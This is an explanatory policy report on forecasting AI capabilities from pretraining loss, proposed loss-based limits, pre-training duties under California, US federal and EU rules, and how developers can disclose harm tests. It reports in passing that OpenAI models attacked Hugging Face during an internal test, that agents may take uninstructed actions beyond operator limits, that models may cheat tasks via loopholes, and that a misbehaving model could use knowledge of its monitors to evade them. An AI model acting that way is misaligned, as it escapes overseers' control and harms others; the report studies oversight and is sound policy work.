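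Post-training causes an even bigger problem for forecasts, and outsiders had little data on its size until November 2026. That month, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which compares those losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single number that combines many benchmarks. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures.

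| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scored below o1 and o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart, so nearly all of the company's progress in that time, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, must have come from later training and from models that reason at length before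 answering.

### How accurate have forecasts been?

Forecasts of ordinary test scores have been fairly accurate under favourable conditions. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI recorded predictions of its scores on groups of programming problems. Most were close, though the model did worse than expected on the easiest group. Bhagia and colleagues (2024) used small models to predict the loss of two large ones, then used that loss to predict the large models' test scores. The predictions were within two percentage points of the actual scores on four multiple-choice tests, and the small models used about 1 percent as much compute as the large ones.

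Scores on those tests changed predictably with scale. But Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined published data on how task scores change with scale and found a predictable pattern in only 39 percent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the pattern completely.

Forecasts for agents have a shorter record. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale et al., 2025) predicted that the best agents would solve 87 percent of the software problems in the SWE-bench Verified test by the start of 2026. Anthropic reported 80.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the forecast was about six points too high. That is a good result for a forecast about a whole industry, although the maximum score of 100 percent limits how wrong a high forecast can be.

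Open-ended measures have produced larger errors. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR once estimated that this horizon doubled every seven months, but *METR Time Horizons* reports a doubling time of about three and a half months for recent models. That is growth of about 10 times a year instead of 3.3, so a forecast made at the old rate would be too low by a factor of three after one year and nine after two.

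Anthropic's trend line underestimated one of the models that mattered most, Claude Mythos Preview, which has advanced hacking ability. The company fitted a straight line to the capability scores of its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.7 scored within about a point of the line, but Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it, which is about five months of progress at the earlier rate.

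Experts have also misjudged when AI models would gain a dangerous ability. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, most participants did not expect a model to match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already done so by spring 2025. Matching virologists on this test does not mean a model can produce a biological weapon, but a company that had planned its safeguards around the experts' forecast would have been at least five years late.

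### The break in the trend

Pachocki's loss figures come from a fixed set of OpenAI's own code that the models had not trained on. Overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these are ordinary losses per token, the typical probability a model gave the correct token rose from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 47 percent at a loss of 0.76, and would be about 50 percent between 0.68 and 0.70. No one could have predicted the mathematical results from these percentages.

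Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the 13 models for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. The speed-up ranges from four to ten times depending on how they fit the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A fall in loss from 0.90 to 0.76 would have taken more than six years at the old rate and takes about eleven months at the new one.

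The break may partly reflect OpenAI's own history. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. Anthropic's curve gives this some support. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The break may also be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, and that OpenAI admits its set of test code is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company also changed how it splits text into tokens, which could distort the older part of the curve.

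None of these explanations contradicts scaling laws. A scaling law relates loss to compute for one recipe, while a trend over the years also reflects changes in recipes, budgets and business decisions. OpenAI could probably have forecast much of the fall in 2026 from small runs with its new recipe, but an outsider could not have done so by extending the public trend. A regulator that wants a useful forecast therefore has to ask developers for the results of their small runs.

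Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch capability index nor METR's own shows a break matching the one in loss. Researchers at METR suggest that models also differ in how well they use longer answers, and that OpenAI's models have varied in this over time. Conversely, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was barely changing.

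The timing also varies by company. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI's capability scores began rising faster in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found no acceleration on one of four measures, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. A developer that forecasts a dangerous ability from a general index assumes that the two rise together, which may not be true.

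### Limits based on loss

OpenAI wants to use loss to set limits as well as to make forecasts. Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. They argued that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that developers would need safeguards in place before each step up. The limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

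One advantage of a loss limit for a rule that applies before training is that a developer can forecast from small runs whether a planned model will cross it. Developers can forecast compute too, but unlike compute, loss also reflects better algorithms. This difference matters now that Anthropic has trained most of its 2026 models below the 10^26 compute line.

Kaplan accepts that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but argues against relying on it as a limit. A limit set between the losses of o3 and GPT-4.5 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and let through the more capable o3. Companies would have reason to stop at the limit and focus on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Lorica, drawing on Anthropic's reply, adds that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

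Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe how a company might cheat such a limit. It could build a model that never writes the letter Z because it gives Z a probability of zero. A single Z in the test text would then make the model's loss infinite, although the model may be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one, such as an odd way of dividing text into tokens. Unused improvements would also accumulate under the limit, and a company that broke the agreement or a thief who stole them could then use them. Larsen and colleagues would still adopt the limit, preferably with restrictions on new training methods, because it would slow development for a time and the industry could amend it later.

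Kaplan would replace the single limit with a capability score taken after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. The first two require a trained model, so they are better suited to deciding whether to use a model than whether to start a training run. Auditors inside the companies would check the numbers. A company can still delay a run based on what it already knows. According to Faisal, in late November Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by six weeks, citing concerns about AI improving itself.

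Outsiders know little about the models on which such decisions depend. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) points out that Anthropic's chart includes three models it had not released, from August, September and November. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. A public forecast based on released models would therefore start below the capability level the company had already reached.

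### What a developer can know in advance

The most reliable parts of a pre-training assessment are the planned compute, the chips, the dates and the forecast of loss for a fixed recipe. A developer can also usually predict the new model's minimum capabilities, because it has tested earlier models and a larger model trained the same way seldom does much worse. Kaplan similarly says that loss tends to indicate the least a model can do but not the most.

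The most a model will be able to do is still a matter of judgement, because it depends on reinforcement learning that the developer has not finished designing, on tools that may not exist yet and on how much computation users will pay for. The threat model requires more guesses, such as how much practical help an amateur would still need to make a pathogen. Developers therefore cannot calculate from loss alone when a model will reach a higher risk tier, though the EU requires them to estimate it.

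Forecasts are therefore much more useful for justifying precautions than for ruling them out. A developer has good reason to install stronger security before the run if it predicts that its model will probably cross a capability threshold, but it still has to check whether the model crosses the threshold even if it predicts otherwise.

Checkpoint tests make the check possible because each forecast covers a smaller increase in compute. Compute grows 600-fold between Larkspur's largest small model and the end of pretraining, but it only doubles between scheduled checkpoints. Snell and colleagues could sometimes anticipate a new ability within a fourfold increase. The tests at the start of reinforcement learning and during it deserve the most effort, because a pretraining checkpoint might resemble GPT-4o when the finished model will resemble o3. Each result also shows how accurate the developer's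 forecast was. After a few models, a regulator could see how often results had fallen outside the predicted ranges, and require wider ranges or earlier safeguards for the next run.

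## Which laws have set duties before training?

No law in force in the EU or the United States requires a full risk assessment before training begins. California came closest in 2024 with a bill that the governor vetoed. A US executive order required companies to report planned training runs until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU has the strongest rules now in force. Developers must notify the European Commission once they know that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, which is usually before training starts, but they only have to complete their first full assessment before the model goes on the market.

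### California's vetoed bill

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Developers would estimate the cost from cloud prices at the start of training. The bill also covered anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. A state agency was to update the compute thresholds every year from 2027.

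It was meant to prevent "critical harm". That included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The term also included harm on that scale from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by skilled and well-funded attackers. It also had to be able to promptly shut down the training run, the model and every copy or modified version under its control. Under that clause, a court might have had to decide whether stopping OpenAI's run of 20 September 2026 by hand after two and a half hours was prompt enough.

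The longest clause required the developer to have a written safety and security protocol describing its protections, its procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the conditions for a full shutdown. The tests had to allow for later changes to the model, such as fine-tuning or new tools. Named senior staff had to make sure the developer followed the protocol, and an outsider had to be able to tell readily whether it had.

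The developer also had to publish the protocol before training and send a copy to the state's attorney general. It could redact only what was necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information, and the attorney general could ask for the full text. After any material change, the developer had 30 days to publish the new version.

The protocol was a plan for a later assessment. A developer did not have to judge whether the model could cause critical harm until it was about to release the model or use it for anything other than training and evaluation. At that point the developer also had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and it could not go ahead if the risk was unreasonable. No clause required the developer to forecast the model's capabilities. The security measures had to suit the model's risks, which a developer can hardly judge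 without some forecast, but it did not have to write the forecast down.

In 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Under the exception for evaluation, the duty to assess the models would not yet have applied. Only the security and shutdown duties, which began before training, would have covered the test.

Cloud companies also had to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, assess whether the customer intended to train one, and be able to shut down the machines. The attorney general could ask for the records.

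From 2026, developers would have needed an independent audit and a statement of compliance every year, with the statement signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. They would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. The attorney general could have sought up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or about $10 million and $30 million for the cheapest covered model. These penalties would have applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. A company that trained a model without a protocol but caused no such harm or threat would mainly have risked a court order.

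Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that it could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the model was used in high-risk settings or with sensitive data. Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

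None of these reasons specifically concerned the duties before training. The point about size looks stronger now that a co-founder of Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, but it supports a different threshold more than it counts against early safeguards. SB 53, which California passed the next year, nevertheless omitted the duties before training.

### Federal rules and bills

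Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, is the only federal measure so far to have covered planned training runs. It applied to companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report their current and planned training, how they protected it from attack, who held the model weights, how they secured those weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws.

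The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry, and the Commerce Department began collecting reports in early 2024. Companies had to disclose their training plans but did not have to assess the risks before training. In September 2024 the department proposed quarterly reports covering training planned for the next six months. It never completed that rule, and Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

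A month earlier, Mitt Romney and four other U.S. senators had introduced S.5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). The bill would have required government approval before a model's release. A developer would have had to evaluate its model with a government-designed test, notify a new office in the Commerce Department and submit the results. The office would have had up to 90 days to review them and could have prohibited deployment if the developer had not sufficiently reduced chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison.

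S.5616 would not have required developers to notify the government of a training run or to assess the model beforehand. But during development, they would have had to follow federal standards for the cybersecurity of their model weights and for reducing risk during training and "data curation and processing". Data is prepared before pretraining, so these standards could have affected a model before its training run began.

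But read literally, the bill's definitions might have kept its training standards from applying to a model until after its release. The bill counted anyone taking steps to start a training run as a developer, but it covered a model only if users in the United States had access to it. The bill lapsed two weeks after the senators introduced it, when Congress ended its session.

### Notification in the EU

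The EU's notification rule, in the European Commission's *Article 52*, gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after its model passes the compute threshold or "it becomes known" that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when a developer should know. The Commission expects companies to estimate total training compute before the main pretraining run starts, because they plan large runs and allocate chips in advance. If the estimate is above 10^25, the company has to notify the Commission. If it is lower, the company should keep track of its compute in case the model crosses the threshold later.

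In the notice, the developer gives only the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and an explanation of how it arrived at the number. Larkspur would report 9.0 × 10^26 FLOP and would not have to mention cyberattacks or its 50 percent threshold. It might not have to send the notice before training. The rule requires notice "without delay", but a company that finished its estimate the day before the run could argue that it still had two weeks.

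A developer has to explain more if it wants an exemption. It can argue that its model will be weaker than the most advanced ones despite the compute used to train it, and the Commission then expects it to share any forecasts it has of the model's test scores, such as those based on scaling laws. The guidelines ask only developers making this argument for such forecasts. The Commission does not accept planned safeguards as a reason for an exemption, and the developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the request.

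### When the duty to assess begins

CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four obligations for developers under Article 55 of the AI Act: evaluating the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and securing the model and its infrastructure. The article's text, which the compliance firm Prighter reproduces in *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, covers risks from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use.

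According to the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pretraining run, and the developer has to assess its risks continuously from then on. The duty therefore does not cover the smaller experiments that come earlier. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Act does not specify how a company should carry out these duties. One way is to follow the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted. The part that applies to models with systemic risk is the *Safety & Security Chapter*, available in full from the European Commission.

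Companies that sign the chapter promise to write a safety framework and confirm it through their own approval process. They must confirm it no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. They then send the full text to the AI Office within five business days. One framework can cover all of a company's models, so established developers already have one when they plan a new training run.

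A newcomer could be well into training before it sends its framework to the AI Office. If Larkspur finished its estimate on the first day of its run and used all the time allowed, it would notify the Commission on day 14, confirm its framework on day 42 and send it to the AI Office around day 49. On day 46, its model had completed 45 percent of the simulated attacks.

The framework has to define measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk, much like capability thresholds, and at least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The company describes the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimates when it will have a model that passes the highest tier its models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but the company has to explain its assumptions.

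This is the closest any law or official code now in force comes to requiring a forecast. Unlike the forecast in a pre-training assessment, it concerns the company's models in general. Larkspur might write that it expects to pass its cyber threshold within a year, without predicting how its current model will score at each checkpoint.

### Tests during training

Signatories also promise to run lighter tests at "trigger points" throughout the model's life. A company can define these points by criteria such as time, training compute, stage of development or the tools a model can use. The tests can be automated and do not have to meet the chapter's standards for full evaluations. Larkspur's rule of testing at each doubling of compute would qualify, but much less frequent testing might too, because the company chooses the points and only has to justify them.

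A worrying result can require the company to investigate further or carry out a full assessment early. Otherwise, the company must complete the full assessment before putting the model on the market, and repeat it after certain changes. The company identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If any risk is unacceptable, the company adds safeguards and repeats the process. The assessment must always cover four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Outside evaluators must take part unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

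Under a commitment that sounds much stricter, signatories will "only proceed with the development" of a model if its systemic risks are acceptable, and they must also act if the risks are likely to become unacceptable soon. Read strictly, this would require a company to stop training when a checkpoint gave bad results. But a company with vague standards could comply without ever pausing training, because each company sets its own standard for acceptable risk, and the chapter does not require a full assessment on which to base the decision until the model is nearly ready for sale.

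The security commitments also apply during training. Developers must protect unreleased weights with encryption and access controls, keep a register of everywhere they are stored, and isolate models to reduce the risk that they copy themselves elsewhere. Developers can add these protections in stages as the model grows more capable.

### What the AI Office and the public see

The main document is the model report, which the developer must give to the AI Office by the time it places the model on the market. In the report, the developer must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state what would make that justification fail. The report must include all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, so that officials can judge the results for themselves. The developer must also attach any reports by outside evaluators that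 it is free to share.

In the report, the company describes how it plans to develop the model over the next six months and how its more advanced models may differ. It must also mention scaling laws that suggest new ways to improve models. The company submits each report when a model is finished, but an official who read several of them could learn a good deal about the next training run.

| Document | Deadline | What the AI Office receives | What the public sees |
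|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP | The compute estimate and the method | The model's name, once it is on the Commission's list |
| Safety framework | Four weeks after notification, and at least two weeks before market placement | The full text | A summary, but only if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Model report | By market placement | The full text, apart from any redactions that national security law requires | A summary, on the same condition |
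| Incident report | 2 to 15 days after learning of the model's involvement, depending on the harm | A first report, updates and a final report | Nothing |

If the AI Office believes a company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim model report first and the full one up to 15 business days later, when the model may already be on sale. After that, it normally has to update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

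The public gets much less. Companies can omit commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards from the summaries. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that is no riskier than an earlier one. CSET criticised this rule because it leaves outsiders with little to examine. Every developer must also publish a summary of its training content, but that rule serves mainly to protect copyright.

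### Models that never go on sale

The EU AI Act may not cover a model that its developer never intends to release. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. The Act also defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. The model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for release, so on this reading its developer may have had no duty under the Act to assess it.

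Article 55's reference to development suggests a broader reading, as does the European Commission's view that a model's lifecycle begins with pretraining. The Commission's *General FAQ* also says that companies must notify the Commission "when developing" a systemic-risk model. Both readings can be partly right. If a company plans to sell a model, the duties plausibly cover its training from the start. It is much less plausible that they cover a model that stays inside the company, and such models caused some of the worst incidents of 2026.

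### Who signed, and what has the Commission done?

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter. Meta refused to sign, and the list includes no leading Chinese developers. As the law firm activeMind.legal notes, a company that has not signed the Code must still obey the Act and use "alternative adequate means" to show the Commission that it complies.

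The duties have applied since August 2025, a year before the Commission gained its powers to evaluate models and impose fines. The Commission can also demand documents from developers (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). For models that were on the market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about their Article 55 duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Huxiu reports that more than 30 companies received requests, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).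 The Commission appears not to have fined any developer or recalled any model by early December.

Its capacity to check what companies send is limited. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A year earlier, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter recommended 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit. They assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years.

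## What does it mean to disclose harm testing?

Disclosure can mean reporting to a regulator or to the public. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the AI Office receives a model's test results with samples of its answers, while the public gets a summary at most. A company could meet a loosely worded duty to "publish its tests" by announcing that it had checked its model for biological risk and found the risk acceptable. Nobody outside the company could tell from this how hard the testers had looked.

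### From a bare claim to a full account

The least a company can disclose is that it ran a test. This has some value, because it shows which dangers the company looked for. But "test" can mean red-teaming, a benchmark or an uplift study. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for the model. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people do with the model to how well others do with ordinary tools such as a search engine.

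Readers also need to know which version of the model the company tested. An early version may be much weaker than the one released. A version with its safeguards on may refuse to answer, so a low score is poor evidence of what an attacker could get by defeating them. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend testing with and without safeguards. They note that OpenAI's o1 did better on two such tests with its safeguards than without them, possibly because the training that removed its refusals also made it less capable. Testing only the version without safeguards would have underestimated the model.

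The result also depends on how hard the testers try. They can give a model better instructions, search tools, more time or several attempts at each task. McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical report in which a model scores 47 percent under standard conditions and 64 percent with better supporting software, higher limits on time and text, and the best of five attempts. If a company published only the lower score, it would be accurate, but a determined attacker could easily get a higher one.

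Changes to the test matter too. For its o3 model, OpenAI turned a multiple-choice biology benchmark into an open-ended one to make it harder and more realistic. That was probably an improvement, but anyone comparing o3 with models tested on the original needs to know about the change. Scores can also be too high because a model cheated, for instance by exploiting a loophole in a task. The US standards institute, NIST, suggests that testers review transcripts to catch this.

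A score needs a measure of uncertainty, particularly in uplift studies, which tend to be small because they need human volunteers. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares several of these studies. OpenAI's 2024 study had 100 participants and found at most mild uplift. A 2025 laboratory study by Anthropic had eight participants and found no evidence of uplift, but the comparison lists no statistical analysis for it. A study of eight people could easily miss a real effect.

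Even a precise score means little until the company explains what score would have worried it. McCaslin and colleagues ask whether a result could "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability. In one of their examples, novices score 60 percent on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model that scores lower almost certainly lacks expert skill, but a higher score doesn't show that it has that skill, because the test is easier than real laboratory work. The company would then have to test the model further. It should also disclose when it chose the threshold, since a threshold chosen after the test can always be set just above the model's score.

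Companies have a reason to leave out tests that failed or that they abandoned. A run that crashed may deserve only a line, but other omitted tests might have produced the most worrying score. Occasionally the test itself does harm, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from three US agencies, covers cases in which AI agents take significant, uninstructed actions that break their operator's limits, as well as near-misses. It recommends that companies coordinate with anyone affected, notify the government and share information publicly. A model report should at least mention any such incident that interrupted a test or changed its result.

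The last thing to disclose is what the company decided and how the results affected that decision. McCaslin and colleagues also want to know whether anyone disagreed about what the results meant, and how long staff had to interpret them before release. The timing matters because results that arrive two days before a launch are unlikely to delay it.

### Current reporting standards

McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies for their standard, STREAM. Its 28 criteria cover the test's relevance to a specific threat, how the testers built and graded it, how they drew out the model's abilities, the model's scores, the human or other baseline for comparison, and how the testers interpreted the results. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. For example, it earns half a point on uncertainty for giving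 a confidence interval and the full point if it also gives the number of runs.

Companies can meet many of the criteria in a few sentences, but they have to do so in the model report itself, even if the information is available elsewhere, so that readers can find everything in one place. Points are given only for reporting, so a company that perfectly described a useless test would get full marks, though its readers could then see that the test was useless. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the criteria to three reports from spring 2025, before the standard existed.

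Governments have mostly issued voluntary guidance, most of it about benchmarks. In January 2026 NIST published a draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, with a section on analysing and reporting results, and invited comments on it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, published *Best Practice* (2026). *Best Practice* advises testers to define in advance what they are measuring, check whether the model might have seen the questions in training, and record any changes they make to the test along the way, with the reason for each and its effect on the results.

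The network's document leaves out red-teaming and uplift studies and mostly leaves tests of agents to other guidance. These three kinds of testing are closer to the ways a catastrophe might happen, so official advice is most lacking where it would be most useful. NIST has started to fill the gap with a draft on uplift studies, announced in its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) and open for comment until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI.

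The EU's Code of Practice requires more of the companies that sign it. Their evaluations must have internal validity, meaning that the score reflects the model and not a flaw in the test, and external validity, meaning that the result holds under real conditions. Other testers must also be able to reproduce the evaluations.

The most useful official advice on what to make public is *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, Canada's innovation ministry. It recommends that testers disclose at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the result and any conflict of interest. It also recommends a confidence interval for almost every score.

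### A worked example: 12 tasks out of 60

Suppose Larkspur, the invented company, has finished training its model and tests it on 60 laboratory troubleshooting tasks in biology. Before the test, the company set a threshold of 30 percent, the average score of biology graduates who attempted the same tasks with a search engine. The model solves 12 tasks, or 20 percent. Larkspur could truthfully publish one line: "The model scored below our threshold for biological risk."

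The 60 tasks are only a sample of all the similar tasks that Larkspur could have written, and a different 60 might have produced a different score. A 95 percent confidence interval gives a range for the model's underlying success rate. If Larkspur repeated the test many times with new tasks, about 95 percent of the intervals it calculated would contain the true rate. A common formula, the Wilson interval, is:

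[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.20), n is the number of tasks (60) and z is 1.96, the standard value for 95 percent. The formula becomes (0.232 ± 0.106) ÷ 1.064, which gives a range of about 12 to 32 percent that includes the 30 percent threshold.

If the model's true rate were exactly 30 percent, it would still solve 12 or fewer of 60 tasks about 6 percent of the time. Few people would accept a 6 percent chance of missing a dangerous ability without further testing. Using more tasks would help, since a model that solved 20 of 100 would have an interval of about 13 to 29 percent, with its upper end just below the threshold.

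Abandoned tests also matter here. If Larkspur ran ten separate tests of this kind and published only the lowest score, a model exactly at the threshold would have about a 44 percent chance of producing at least one score of 12 or lower. The published score and interval would look the same as if Larkspur had run only one test.

A fuller disclosure might read:

> We tested a near-final copy of the model, trained not to refuse, on 60 laboratory troubleshooting tasks. It solved 12 on the first attempt (20 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 12 to 32 percent). With five attempts at each task, it solved 16 (27 percent, with an interval of 17 to 39 percent). Two staff members spent three weeks improving its instructions and tools. Before testing, we set a threshold of 30 percent, the average score of 20 biology graduates using a search engine. Both intervals include the threshold, so we cannot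 rule out that the model matches the graduates. We discarded one earlier run, in which the model solved 7 tasks, because its search tool had failed. One of our four graders thought the marking was too strict. We will treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold, release it only with our stronger safeguards, and test it on 100 more tasks. We are withholding the tasks because they describe methods for handling dangerous pathogens. A government institute has read the tasks and confirms that they do.

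The full statement takes less than a page and reveals nothing that would help anyone make a weapon. It gives Larkspur a reason to add extra protection, which the one-line version suggests the model doesn't need. If the model also solved a fifth of the new tasks, the combined interval would be about 15 to 27 percent, and the company would have a much better argument for relaxing the safeguards.

The interval assumes that the tasks are independent, so the real uncertainty is larger if many of them test the same technique. It also doesn't account for error in the threshold, which is an estimate based on 20 graduates. No formula can show what a better team of testers would have got the model to do.

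### Reasons to withhold

Some test material is too dangerous to publish. A good test of whether a model can help make a weapon may contain correct instructions for making one. ISED points out that a full account of how red-teamers defeated a model's safeguards would show attackers how to do the same. Even a score alone could do harm if attackers used it to choose a model.

Companies also want to protect trade secrets. Testers' techniques for getting the best performance out of a model can resemble those that make it a better product. Security details are sensitive too. Delaney and colleagues argue that when companies decide what to redact, they should consider that a misbehaving AI model might read the report. A model that knew how its monitors worked might avoid them more easily.

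Published tests can also end up in the training data of later models. A model that has seen the answers will score well whether or not it has the ability being tested. Test designers sometimes insert a unique string of characters, called a canary string, so that developers can find and remove the material. But a developer can use published questions to generate similar ones for training. ISED concludes that only withholding a large share of a test substantially reduces the risk.

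These are good reasons to withhold particular details, but few justify withholding the result. McCaslin and colleagues remove the pathogen's name, the genetic changes and the laboratory steps from a sample test question, but readers can still see that it requires a detailed protocol and is about as difficult as the average question on the test. ISED similarly recommends that testers who can't release a dataset explain how they built and checked it, and perhaps provide harmless examples.

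A company can deal with contamination by publishing the score but keeping the questions private. It can also let someone else hold the questions. In July, NIST (2026) launched a programme in which developers can volunteer their models for tests on unseen data.

Trade secrecy is a weak reason for withholding scores, intervals and thresholds, because these reveal little about how a company built its model. It is a better reason for withholding the exact prompts and software that testers used. A company that withholds those can still disclose how many people worked on the test, how long they spent on it, and what kinds of tools the model had.

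When a company redacts a passage, readers can't tell whether it did so to protect the public or itself. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that companies show sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement in the model report. The statement's value depends on who makes it and how much access they had. Still, if a company marks a redaction and gives a reason, a regulator can ask to see the missing text, which it wouldn't know to do if the company never mentioned the test.

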